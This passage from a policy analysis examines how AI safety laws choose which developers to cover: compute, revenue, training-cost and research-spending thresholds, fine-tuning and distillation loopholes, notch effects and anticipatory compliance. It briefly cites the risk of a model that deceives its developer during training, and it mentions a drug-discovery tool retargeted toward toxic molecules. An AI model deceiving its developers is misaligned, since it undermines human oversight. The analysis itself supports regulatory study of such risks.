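All seven tests cover the large lab, and all exempt the fine-tuner if only its own work counts. The tests differ on the funded lab and the retailer. The federal bill exempts the funded lab only because it has sold nothing, and even modest sales would bring it in.

### Training compute

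A developer can work out its training compute before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed it achieves in practice. If 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second run at 40% of it, they reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The other method starts from the model and works for many language models:

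C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10²⁶ operations. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in these estimates, so a model whose developer estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations could be slightly above the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

This early warning is the best argument for compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that regulators can verify the figure after training. It recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, since it is only a rough guide to danger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article written after California's governor questioned such thresholds, describes a two-stage system. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities,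 and the government would restrict only those with bad results. Without this filter, every new model would need the tests, and many start-ups couldn't pay for them. Nobody knows how many users a model will have or what harm it will do until it is released, though either might seem a fairer basis for regulation.

The filter will catch some harmless models, perhaps including the retailer's, but EU law lets providers contest the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and can argue at the same time that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, though the retailer would still have to make its case to a regulator.

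Dangerous models that fall below the threshold are a bigger problem. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini. This small model from September 2024 beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, even though OpenAI almost certainly trained it with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Its performance came partly from using more computing power when answering a question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

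Specialized models need even less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how researchers switched MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, from looking for the least toxic molecules to looking for the most toxic. It found tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. A threshold like that would not affect any of the invented firms, but it might affect a small biotechnology company.

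### Revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made the fullest case for revenue tests. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that lawmakers usually want to regulate large platforms but choose tests that also catch start-ups. An expensive building suggests a large builder, but a small AI team may raise a great deal of money and spend most of it on computing power because it can't compete otherwise. Revenue arrives only after a product has succeeded, when the company can pay for lawyers and auditors.

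In a later a16z conversation, *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller describes seven-person companies where most people have doctorates in computer science and no one has a legal background. Some teams of a few PhD students have raised more than $100 million. Appenzeller says writing an impact report is a major task for such teams and slows them down against competitors.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that a revenue test exempts for as long as they rely on investors' money instead of revenue. The argument about small teams is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that can buy $200 million of computing power can hire someone to write a safety framework.

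Whoever argues for it, a revenue test is practical because companies already calculate revenue for their accounts, and nobody has to decide what counts as training. But the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company may train a powerful model and use it internally long before the main duties begin. Thieves could steal the funded lab's model before the lab had made its first sale.

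Appenzeller and Perault would not see this as much of a gap, because they want governments to regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some of the worst risks, such as a model that deceives its developer, arise during training, and that users can do little to detect them. If they are right, regulators need a test that can apply before a company has customers.

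The level of a revenue threshold matters as much as the choice of revenue. Appenzeller and Perault criticize a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold, which would cover the fine-tuner. They suggest modeling a better threshold on the $550 billion cutoff in a congressional bill on online platforms, and also mention a Texas proposal set at $100 billion in revenue. A $100 billion threshold would cover the retailer and exempt the large lab, which is the opposite of what a law on frontier AI is meant to do.

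The a16z conversation treats even California's $500 million revenue threshold as too low for some firms, because one company reached that annual run rate after about 15 months with few employees. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, while California counts actual revenue. California also requires a model above 10²⁶ operations, so rapid sales growth alone would not make a company a covered developer.

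### Training cost

A cost test covers almost the same firms as a compute test when the two thresholds match. California's vetoed SB 1047 used both, and would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. The cost test was mainly meant to keep the law from reaching smaller developers as computing became cheaper.

Spending tests are difficult to apply because it is hard to decide which costs belong to a model. Suppose one company spends $40 million training a model and another spends $10 million improving it. The second company's model cost $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the rule counts the original training. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's open Llama model on reasoning examples from one of its own models. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run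 cost under $1,000. Their estimate rises to close to $1 billion when they include all the related research by both companies.

They also estimate that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. Counting those costs would bring more start-ups under a law, but ignoring them would give a poor picture of how much a developer can afford. Perault notes in the conversation that some bills don't specify the period over which costs add up. With a $100 million threshold and no time limit, a company that spent $10 million a year would reach it after ten years.

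SB 1047 avoided the worst of this by counting only the cost of computing power, at market prices. Such a test is close to a compute test expressed in dollars, and it also misses small, capable models. Developers can estimate the cost before training, but less reliably than the compute, because prices change and they may have to restart a failed run.

### Yearly research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose testing companies instead of individual models. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A company knows its budget before it trains anything, so this test gives almost as much warning as a compute test. It also counts spending on failed runs, salaries and experiments without assigning it to particular models.

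Among the invented firms, the spending test best separates companies working at the frontier from the rest. It covers the funded lab, whose $1.5 billion budget is a better sign of what it can afford than its lack of sales. It exempts the retailer, whose revenue comes from selling groceries and clothes. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high enough spending threshold spares smaller companies and so reduces the pressure toward a concentrated market.

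Regulating the company also allows duties to cover dangers that have little connection to a single model, such as poor vetting of staff or the theft of a secret training method. A developer might also combine many small models into a system more dangerous than any of them. A law that requires a report for each "new model" has to define when a modified model becomes a new one, whereas a law aimed at the company can require reports at regular intervals. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the institution because its products change quickly, and contrast it with medicines, which regulators approve one by one.

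A law could also get these benefits without a spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it could use a compute threshold to select companies and then regulate each company as a whole, as the state laws partly do.

A company could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could prevent this by applying the common-control rules they use for banks, especially because few companies could plausibly be at the frontier and any attempt would be obvious. Defining the spending may be harder. Their sample wording counts work meant to produce models with broad, human-like reasoning, so a large technology company would have to separate that work from the rest of its AI budget. The test could also exempt a company too soon. A developer that finished a powerful model and then cut its research budget below $1 billion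 would drop out after a year while still selling the model.

The main weakness is that a developer with better methods might build a dangerous model while spending much less than $1 billion a year, and so be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those developers.

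### Models built from other models

A pure compute test covers the fine-tuner only if it counts the compute used to train the original model. That brings the fine-tuner's total to 1.51 × 10²⁶, though it paid for less than 1% of that. Appenzeller points out that a start-up often can't calculate the total, because developers of open models may not reveal how much compute they used.

Ignoring fine-tuning altogether would create a loophole. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, stop, and then continue under the name of fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos look for the point at which fine-tuning becomes retraining. In the scaling data they use, a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, and random variation in the error is about 1%. A fall of 2% is therefore enough to show a real improvement, and the compute needed for it is

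0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount. They round the extra 14.4% up to 15% and recommend counting fine-tuning only above that level. Ordinary fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so almost all small firms would stay exempt. On a model that cost $100 million to train, 15% would cost about $15 million.

The EU has a similar rule with a higher limit. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuner's limit is therefore 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $50 million, and it uses only 10²⁴ operations. A company that crosses the limit by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the company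 takes on the full duties of that tier.

If a firm modifies a model in the systemic-risk tier and neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, its limit becomes a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is a fifteenth of the fine-tuner's normal limit and would cost around $3.3 million to reach. An incumbent that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make the exemption smaller for start-ups that build on its model. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit for now but says the number may grow.

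Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher," and the student learns much of what the teacher can do at a fraction of the cost. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related ways of reusing models can cut the necessary compute by a factor of about ten. Their examples include Orca, a model that a team of six built by learning from OpenAI's models. They propose two remedies:

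- cover any student whose teacher was above the threshold, however small the student is
- lower the threshold tenfold for models made in this way

Both measures would harm entrants more than the loophole they close does. The first would have put Orca's makers under the same rules as OpenAI if the teacher model had been above the threshold. On the second, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organizations worldwide with models above 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024, but they acknowledge that the techniques are inexpensive and many more developers could start using them.

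The EU chose a narrower rule. A provider must count the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded examples, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. The rules for merged models are less clear. The Commission says that a developer who combines the weights of existing models should include the compute used to train them, so two open models of 6 × 10²⁴ operations would together exceed 10²⁵. But merging takes hardly any compute, so the one-third rule might still exempt the firm that merged them. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that companies find such distinctions about modification difficult to interpret in practice.

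A law that applies its test to the company can close one version of the loophole without covering small firms. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could train a large teacher model, never release it, and sell only a small student model. Under the state laws, training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, whatever it sells. An independent start-up that distills the same teacher remains exempt.

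Two other techniques lower the count. Developers can enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters, which takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. They can also let a model use more compute for each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 99% of the training compute. That raises the cost of every answer, so it suits a developer with a few valuable tasks better than one with millions of users. How a developer divides its compute between training and use does not affect a revenue or spending test.

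### Which test protects entrants best

A working group that advised California's governor in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, recommended that lawmakers first consider a rule's purpose when choosing which firms it covers. If they want to protect start-ups, they can use revenue or the number of employees. If they want to prevent misuse, tests of dangerous capabilities fit better. The group said lawmakers should then consider how early a company can know its result, how hard the quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

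The group warned against relying on general measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by headcount. A size test can also cover large companies that are only experimenting with AI. The group advised against using training compute alone and preferred it as a first filter. It found tests of capabilities and of a model's actual impact promising, but doubted that there were enough trustworthy evaluations. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought them under the law. The group wanted lawmakers to be able to change both the threshold and what it measures.

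Combining a compute test with a revenue test, as the states do, protects entrants best. A company must exceed both thresholds to be covered, so the law exempts every firm that either test alone would exempt. But a well-funded lab with low revenue may also escape the main duties and the fines, even if its model is as capable as an incumbent's.

Replacing revenue with yearly research spending would cover that lab and still exempt the fine-tuner. It would add a burden for the entrants most likely to challenge the incumbents, but that seems worthwhile while the duties are as light as they are now. If the law required approval before release, the case for a revenue test would be much stronger, because delay is hardest on a lab without income. Neither combination would cover a small team that distilled a dangerous model from a larger one.

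## What happens to firms that grow up to the threshold

Under the three state laws, an exempt developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations takes on the main duties once its revenue for a calendar year passes $500 million. By then it probably has enough customers to threaten an incumbent. The exemption therefore spares small firms the cost of these duties but makes it more expensive to become large. Economists call a sudden jump in costs at a threshold a notch.

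Suppose the duties cost $5 million a year and a developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. With revenue of exactly $500 million it is exempt and earns $100 million. With $510 million it earns $102 million before compliance costs and $97 million after them. Its profit returns to $100 million only when revenue reaches $525 million, so a firm between those two figures earns less than one that stops at the line. The width of this range is the yearly cost of the duties, C, divided by the profit margin, m:

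ΔR = C / m

At a 10% margin, the range doubles to $50 million. If audits and a licensed verifier brought the cost to $60 million a year, a firm with a 20% margin would need $800 million in revenue to make the same profit as it did at $500 million.

The same notch does more harm at a lower threshold. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the bill, describes an amendment that set the revenue threshold at $100 million. A $25 million range is a quarter of a firm's revenue at that threshold, compared with a twentieth at $500 million.

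### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labor laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, establish a profit-sharing plan and report its labor contracts to the government every month. Large layoffs also become more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and based their main estimates on about 200,000 manufacturers. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In France the number bulges starting at about 46 employees, then drops sharply between 49 and 50. Few firms have 50 employees or slightly more, and at larger sizes the smooth decline resumes at a lower level.

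Their model explains the bulge as a choice by managers. A manager of ability α who hires n workers at wage w produces αf(n), and the firm's profit is

π = αf(n) − wn, with up to 49 employees

π = αf(n) − τwn − F, with 50 or more

Crossing the threshold adds a fixed cost, F, and multiplies the cost of every worker by τ. A manager keeps the firm at 49 workers if it earns more there than it could at any size above the threshold. The excess of firms just below the threshold and the shortage just above it show how many managers make that choice, and the lower number of firms at larger sizes is used to estimate τ. The 2016 revision of the study put τ at 1.023, so the rules cost about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. The total loss came to 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

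With flexible wages, the model implies that the largest firms' profits fell by more than 1%, while small firms' profits rose by about 7% because they paid lower wages and escaped the rules. But the French burden grows with each employee, whereas the duties on AI developers are mostly fixed. In the same model, a purely fixed cost still produces a bulge and a gap, but firms well above the threshold end up slightly larger than they would be without the rule, which is closer to what critics of the AI laws fear. However, this happens only because the rule lowers wages throughout the economy, which a law covering a handful of AI developers would hardly do.

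### US companies near disclosure thresholds

American securities law offers a closer parallel, because its duties consist of reports and audits. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to document and test a company's financial controls and an outside auditor to report on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly delayed this rule for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) below $75 million. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016), Congress permanently exempted these firms from the auditor's report in 2010.

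Companies above the threshold paid substantially more. In *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010), Iliev used the delay as a natural experiment and found that compliance reduced small firms' market value on net. An earlier draft, which Sequence Inc. quotes, found that average yearly audit fees rose from $370,700 to $882,300. McCallen and colleagues, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Those that had to comply paid about 50% more in audit fees and had about 25% higher overheads. Regulators expected the costs to fall as companies gained experience. Costs did fall in 2009 and 2010, but they returned to roughly their early levels from 2011, after regulators began to examine the audits more closely.

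Some companies tried to stay small enough to remain exempt. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2007), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied 6,946 yearly observations of companies worth $150 million or less. They measured how exempt companies differed from covered ones between June 2003 and December 2005, then subtracted the difference between similar groups before the law. By this measure, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below $75 million a year later, in a sample where 77% were below it. Exempt companies also invested less, made fewer acquisitions and paid more cash to shareholders. They disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter. The SEC's test uses the float at the end of that quarter.

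In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) used filings from 1994 to 2018 to study three regulatory thresholds, set at public floats of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. Companies clustered below each threshold while it was in force. They did not cluster before a threshold existed, after its repeal, or at amounts with no rule attached, so the rules very likely caused the clustering. Ewens and colleagues estimated that the combined rules cost the median company the equivalent of 4.1% of its market value.

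The two studies disagree about how companies stayed below the threshold. Gao and colleagues found that they invested less, while Ewens and colleagues found that they mostly borrowed money instead of issuing shares and left their operations unchanged. The difference matters for competition because a company that rearranges its finances can still challenge a larger rival. Ewens and colleagues studied more years and more thresholds, so their result probably deserves more weight, though some companies may well have cut investment in the first years after Sarbanes-Oxley.

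Ewens and colleagues also tested whether these costs kept companies from going public, using 21,066 firms with venture capital backing. Without any of the estimated costs, the yearly chance that such a firm went public after 2000 would have been 1.4% instead of 0.95%. The costs therefore explain only 7.4% of the decline in that chance since before 2000. Removing only the Sarbanes-Oxley costs would have raised it to just 0.96%, because many of the firms were small enough to be exempt, as the exemption's supporters intended.

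Banks show the strongest clustering. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 capped the debit card fees of banks with more than $10 billion in assets and, until Congress relaxed several bank thresholds in 2018, required them to run yearly stress tests. Researchers at the New York Fed counted quarterly observations of banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets. The share below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five years before the law to 77% in the five years after it, according to the MReport, a trade publication. The researchers found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion, where no new rule applied. The fee cap also cut banks' income, so crossing the threshold cost them more than a disclosure duty alone would.

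*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) used this kind of clustering to estimate the cost of the Dodd-Frank rules. The estimated cost was substantial but well below what banks reported. Regulated firms gain from making a rule look expensive, so AI companies' own forecasts of compliance costs may also be too high.

### Why AI developers may pass the line quickly

A French workshop can stay at 49 employees for decades, but a successful AI developer passes $500 million on its way to becoming much larger. The developer used as an example in the a16z conversation reached that annual run rate in about 15 months. At its average pace of $33 million a month, it would take just over three weeks to grow through the $25 million range in which crossing the threshold lowers a firm's profit. The table shows how long a firm spends in that range at two growth rates.

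| Yearly cost of duties | Profit margin | Revenue range where profit is lower | Time in range, growing 10% a year | Time in range, doubling every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | 20% | $500–525 million | 6 months | Under 1 month |
| $5 million | 10% | $500–550 million | 1 year | Under 2 months |
| $60 million | 20% | $500–800 million | 5 years | 8 months |
| $60 million | 10% | $500 million–1.1 billion | 8 years | 14 months |

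A developer that doubles its revenue every year has no reason to stop growing to avoid a $5 million duty. Even the $60 million duty would reduce its profit for about a year at most. The notch matters more to a firm whose growth has slowed, such as one that sells a specialized model to hospitals and grows 10% a year. If the duties were heavy, such a firm could reasonably decide to stay at $490 million in revenue.

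Many AI developers lose money and have investors who care mainly about growth, so profits are the wrong basis for their decision. If investors value a developer at ten times its revenue, giving up $25 million in sales to stay below the threshold lowers its value by $250 million. Complying at a cost of $5 million a year forever is equivalent to paying about $50 million today, at a 10% discount rate. The developer should therefore cross the threshold, and a $1 billion funding round would cover the cost of compliance for 200 years.

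Developers might still shift revenue from one year to the next. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company at $495 million in December could delay a few contracts until January and stay exempt for another year. A fast-growing company couldn't repeat this for long. The tactic resembles the lower second-quarter earnings that Gao and colleagues found.

Some firms can stay under the compute threshold more easily than the revenue threshold. The retailer in the earlier example, which trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, could escape every duty in the state laws by stopping just short of 10²⁶. This would save it around $20 million in computing and, by the scaling rule that Pistillo and Villalobos used, raise its model's error by about 2.8%. The large lab would have to cut its compute from 5 × 10²⁶, which would raise its model's error by 27% and probably ruin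 the product. Any clustering below 10²⁶ is therefore likely to involve companies whose models would otherwise be only slightly over the threshold.

### Start-ups that a large company controls or buys

Affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold. Suppose a start-up has trained a frontier model and sells $30 million of services a year. If a company with $200 billion in revenue buys it, the start-up becomes a large frontier developer even though its own sales haven't changed. Without this rule, a large technology company could put its frontier research into a subsidiary with no revenue and escape the main duties.

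The wording leaves it slightly unclear when the duties begin for an acquired start-up. The threshold depends on what the developer "together with its affiliates" earned in the preceding calendar year, and a start-up bought in June was not yet affiliated with its buyer in that year. The safer reading is that the duties begin with the purchase.

A minority stake counts only if it brings control, which can be hard to judge. Securities law uses similar language about affiliates. Gao and colleagues quote the SEC's explanation that control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, through voting shares, a contract or other means. If courts read the AI laws the same way, a cloud company that owned 30% of a start-up and could veto its main decisions by contract might be an affiliate, and the start-up would then lose its exemption even though it had not been sold.

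Whether the threshold encourages a start-up to sell depends on how close the start-up is to it. The $30 million start-up would lose its exemption if an incumbent bought it, so these duties give it a reason to stay independent. A start-up with $480 million in revenue has a reason to sell, because on its own it will soon have to spend the full $5 million a year on compliance. A covered developer already has a safety framework and compliance staff, so adding the start-up's models might cost it only $1 million.

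The sale would save $4 million a year, which is worth about $40 million today at a 10% discount rate. At ten times revenue the start-up is worth $4.8 billion, so the saving is less than 1% of the price and is unlikely to decide whether the sale happens. If heavier duties cost an independent firm $60 million a year and an incumbent $10 million, the saving would be worth $500 million, more than 10% of the price. A bank or retailer bidding for the same start-up would have to build a compliance program from nothing, so an incumbent could afford to outbid it by a similar amount.

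The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues in a white paper that size thresholds in finance have accelerated consolidation as well as clustering just below them. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. Banks that crossed often grew through acquisitions, since growing well past a threshold spreads the new costs over a larger business. An AI developer could do the same by buying a smaller one, but the incentive is weak at present compliance costs. The state AI laws are too recent to have produced comparable evidence.

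A large company can also use a start-up's model without buying the start-up. *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, points out that size thresholds can favor large buyers who outsource the regulated activity to exempt firms. A bank has no duties under SB 53 if it licenses a model from an exempt start-up, but it does if it buys the start-up. To that extent, the affiliate rule encourages large companies outside the AI industry to buy from entrants instead of acquiring them.

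### Phase-ins, steps and averages

Lawmakers can soften the jump in obligations at a threshold by giving newly covered firms time to comply. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. A fixed start date helps firms that are covered from the beginning, but not a firm that crosses the threshold in 2032. Illinois ties part of its delay to the individual firm, so the audit requirement cannot apply until 90 days after a firm first qualifies as large.

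A longer grace period would help fast-growing developers most. With two years' grace, a developer growing by 50% a year from $500 million would have $1.125 billion in revenue before it paid anything, and a $5 million compliance cost would be 0.4% of that. A developer that had stopped growing at $510 million would face the same jump in costs two years later. The drawback is that a company could sell a dangerous model to many people for two years without being subject to the main duties. Regulators could limit this risk by requiring incident reports and a basic framework immediately and delaying only the audit.

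A grace period with a size limit also creates a new threshold. The JOBS Act of 2012 gave newly public companies with a float below $700 million more time to adopt new accounting rules and excused them from the auditor's report on their controls. Ewens and colleagues found companies clustering below three thresholds, including this one.

Duties can instead rise in steps. If the $5 million burden came in five parts of $1 million, at $500 million in revenue and at every further $100 million up to $900 million, each step would lower profit only over a $5 million range of revenue. The state laws already include one small step: lighter duties for frontier developers below the revenue line. The FRONTIER Act has a further tier for very large developers. But some duties are hard to divide. A regulator can scale a fee to revenue, but a partial audit is of little use. Each extra tier also adds a legal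 definition that can be disputed.

Averaging a firm's size over several years, or requiring it to exceed the threshold for several periods in a row, helps keep one unusual year from bringing it under the law. Dodd-Frank's stress tests applied only to banks that had exceeded $10 billion for four consecutive quarters, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog. Until 2008 the SEC let a small company keep its lighter disclosure rules until its revenue or float had exceeded $25 million for two years running. Measuring size over a longer period also makes it harder for a firm to escape the law by moving a few sales from December to January.

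For AI developers, an average could delay coverage too long. Suppose a lab's revenue is $100 million in its first year, $300 million in its second and $900 million in its third. California's test would cover the lab after the third year. A law using the three-year average, which is $433 million, would exempt it throughout the fourth year, when its revenue might reach $1.5 billion. An average also leaves the notch in place for a firm with steady revenue just above the line.

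Firms also have more reason to avoid crossing a threshold when it is hard to leave the regulated group afterward. Before December 2005, a company that had crossed the SEC's $75 million line could leave only if both its float and its revenue stayed below $25 million for two years, which made crossing nearly permanent. The state AI laws repeat the revenue test every year, so a developer whose revenue falls below $500 million is free of the main duties the following January.

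### The dispute over California's exemption

Out of Control makes the fullest case against SB 53's revenue test. It argues that such thresholds distort firms' growth, as in France, and can reduce the number of challengers that grow large enough to compete with incumbents. The test also counts all of a company's revenue, and around 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them that trained its own frontier model would immediately bear the main duties, which gives these companies a small extra reason to license a model from an existing developer instead. The post concedes that most would do so anyway because training is so expensive.

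Its other objection is that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is no less dangerous because the company that made it has few sales. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the same point in a joint letter that the Assembly committee reproduced in its September analysis. They wanted the law to focus on the model's risk instead of the developer's size, and cited DeepSeek, as the governor's working group had.

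Anthropic defended the exemption in its letter to the committee, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. Anthropic expected to be covered and said it already followed most of the practices the bill required. A company hoping to use the law against start-ups would have had more reason to oppose the exemption than to praise it, though praising it was also politically useful. Anthropic's argument about risk is weak for a company that has already trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, since that company has shown it can build a powerful model.

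The better defense of the revenue line is that it places the notch where firms can more easily afford the duties. If lawmakers dropped the revenue test and kept the compute test, the full duties would begin when a start-up trained its first large model. A cost of $5 million a year would be a quarter of revenue for a start-up with $20 million, compared with 1% for a firm with $500 million. Out of Control accepts that there is a practical case for the exemption, since it may keep the law from becoming a moat, and that there may be no easy way to align coverage with risk.

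## Why exempt developers may follow the rules anyway

Anticipatory compliance means following a rule before, or without, being legally bound by it. If many exempt developers do this, the thresholds protect them less in practice than in law. Some firms start early because they expect to outgrow the exemption. Others don't expect to grow that large, but a customer, cloud provider, investor, insurer, government buyer or court may still expect them to comply.

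### When it pays to start early

A developer that expects to pass the threshold can prepare now or wait. Waiting may mean hiring lawyers at short notice, renegotiating contracts and reconstructing test records for models already on sale. Starting early is cheaper if

C < p × E / (1 + r)^t

Here C is the cost of preparing now, including upkeep until the duties begin, and p is the chance that the law will eventually cover the firm, including if lawmakers lower the threshold. E is how much more an unprepared firm would then have to spend than a prepared one, r is the yearly discount rate, and t is the number of years until the duties begin.

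Two of the hypothetical firms from the comparison of size tests show how much p matters. The funded lab has a frontier model but no sales, and expects to pass $500 million in revenue soon after it starts selling. The fine-tuner has $20 million in revenue and does not expect to train anything near the frontier. The table assumes that preparing now costs $300,000, that an unprepared firm would later pay an extra $1 million, and that the discount rate is 10%.

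| | Funded lab | Fine-tuner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being covered | 80% | 2% |
| Years until then | 2 | 5 |
| Expected saving, in today's money | $661,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost of preparing now | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Start now | Wait |

With a two-year wait, the funded lab benefits from starting early if its chance of being covered by the rules is above 36%.

The rule favors one-time work over yearly expenses. A record-keeping system built today will still be useful in two years, but an audit bought today does not replace the one the law will require later. A firm in the funded lab's position should therefore set up its records early and put off the audits.

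American companies seem to prepare for the Sarbanes-Oxley audit of financial controls before they lose their exemption from it. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined 98 companies that lost the exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median increase in audit fees was $80,000 in the year before the change, $219,000 in the year of the change and $47,000 in the year after. Academics, an auditing firm and members of company audit committees told GAO that exempt companies sometimes pay their auditor to assess their controls in advance. But the companies in the sample were often growing, which raises audit fees anyway, and GAO warns that the sample does not represent all public companies.

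This kind of early compliance adds little to a moat. The funded lab complies early because waiting would cost more, so it is only paying sooner for part of what crossing the threshold would cost.

Pressure from outside is more worrying, because it can reach firms that will never cross. If complying also brings a benefit B, such as a contract that the firm would otherwise lose, the condition becomes

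C < p × E / (1 + r)^t + B

Suppose a large client will not renew a $2 million contract unless the fine-tuner publishes a safety framework. At a 20% profit margin the contract earns $400,000, so the fine-tuner should spend the $300,000 the framework costs, despite being exempt. That is 1.5% of its revenue, compared with 0.003% for an incumbent with $10 billion in revenue.

### Who can impose the rules on an exempt developer

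A customer can make compliance a condition of buying from an exempt developer. A bank that buys software from dozens of suppliers, for example, may find it easier to send them all the same questionnaire than to work out which ones are exempt. An exempt developer then has to pay for the work of answering it or lose the sale. None of the three state laws requires customers to check whether exempt suppliers follow the rules for covered developers, so a buyer that demands compliance does so by choice and can drop the demand if the only suppliers that meet it are expensive.

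Cloud providers have more power over start-ups that need large numbers of chips. A provider could write safety terms into a start-up's rental contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power and develop AI models, so such terms would let an incumbent raise a rival's costs directly, as the dominant firm does in Salop and Scheffman's model. A start-up with several providers to choose from could refuse the terms.

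Investors may ask a start-up about compliance before funding it. They make most of their money from the few companies that grow very large, and a frontier developer that grows that large will be covered by the rules. An investor may therefore care more about early preparation than a founder who is trying to survive the next year. The start-up pays for this preparation, though possibly with the investor's money.

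An insurer that covers harm from AI systems can charge more, or refuse cover, if a developer has no written framework for testing its models. A framework that costs $300,000 and reduces the premium by $50,000 a year would take six years to pay for itself, ignoring interest, which is a long time for a start-up. A government buyer can exclude any bidder without a framework or an audit. Only developers that want government work would bear that cost, but for some of them it may be most of the market.

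Courts could hold exempt developers to the same rules after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and common industry practice is evidence of what counts as reasonable. If every covered developer tests its models for a certain danger before release, an injured person's lawyer will ask why the exempt developer did not. The developer can answer that lawmakers deliberately exempted it, but a court might not accept that as a complete defense. Suppose skipping the tests raises the yearly chance of losing a $20 million case by one percentage point. The expected cost is $200,000 a year, enough to justify some testing. A start-up with $2 million in assets has less to fear, because it would go bankrupt before paying the full amount.

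The case for these channels rests on reasoning and on parallels from other fields. It lacks the evidence that would settle the matter, such as surveys, contract terms, insurance forms, purchasing rules or court rulings that tie exempt developers' behavior to the frontier laws. The laws are very new, and only California's is in force. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how many exempt developers comply because someone else requires it.

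### Small companies that signed the European code

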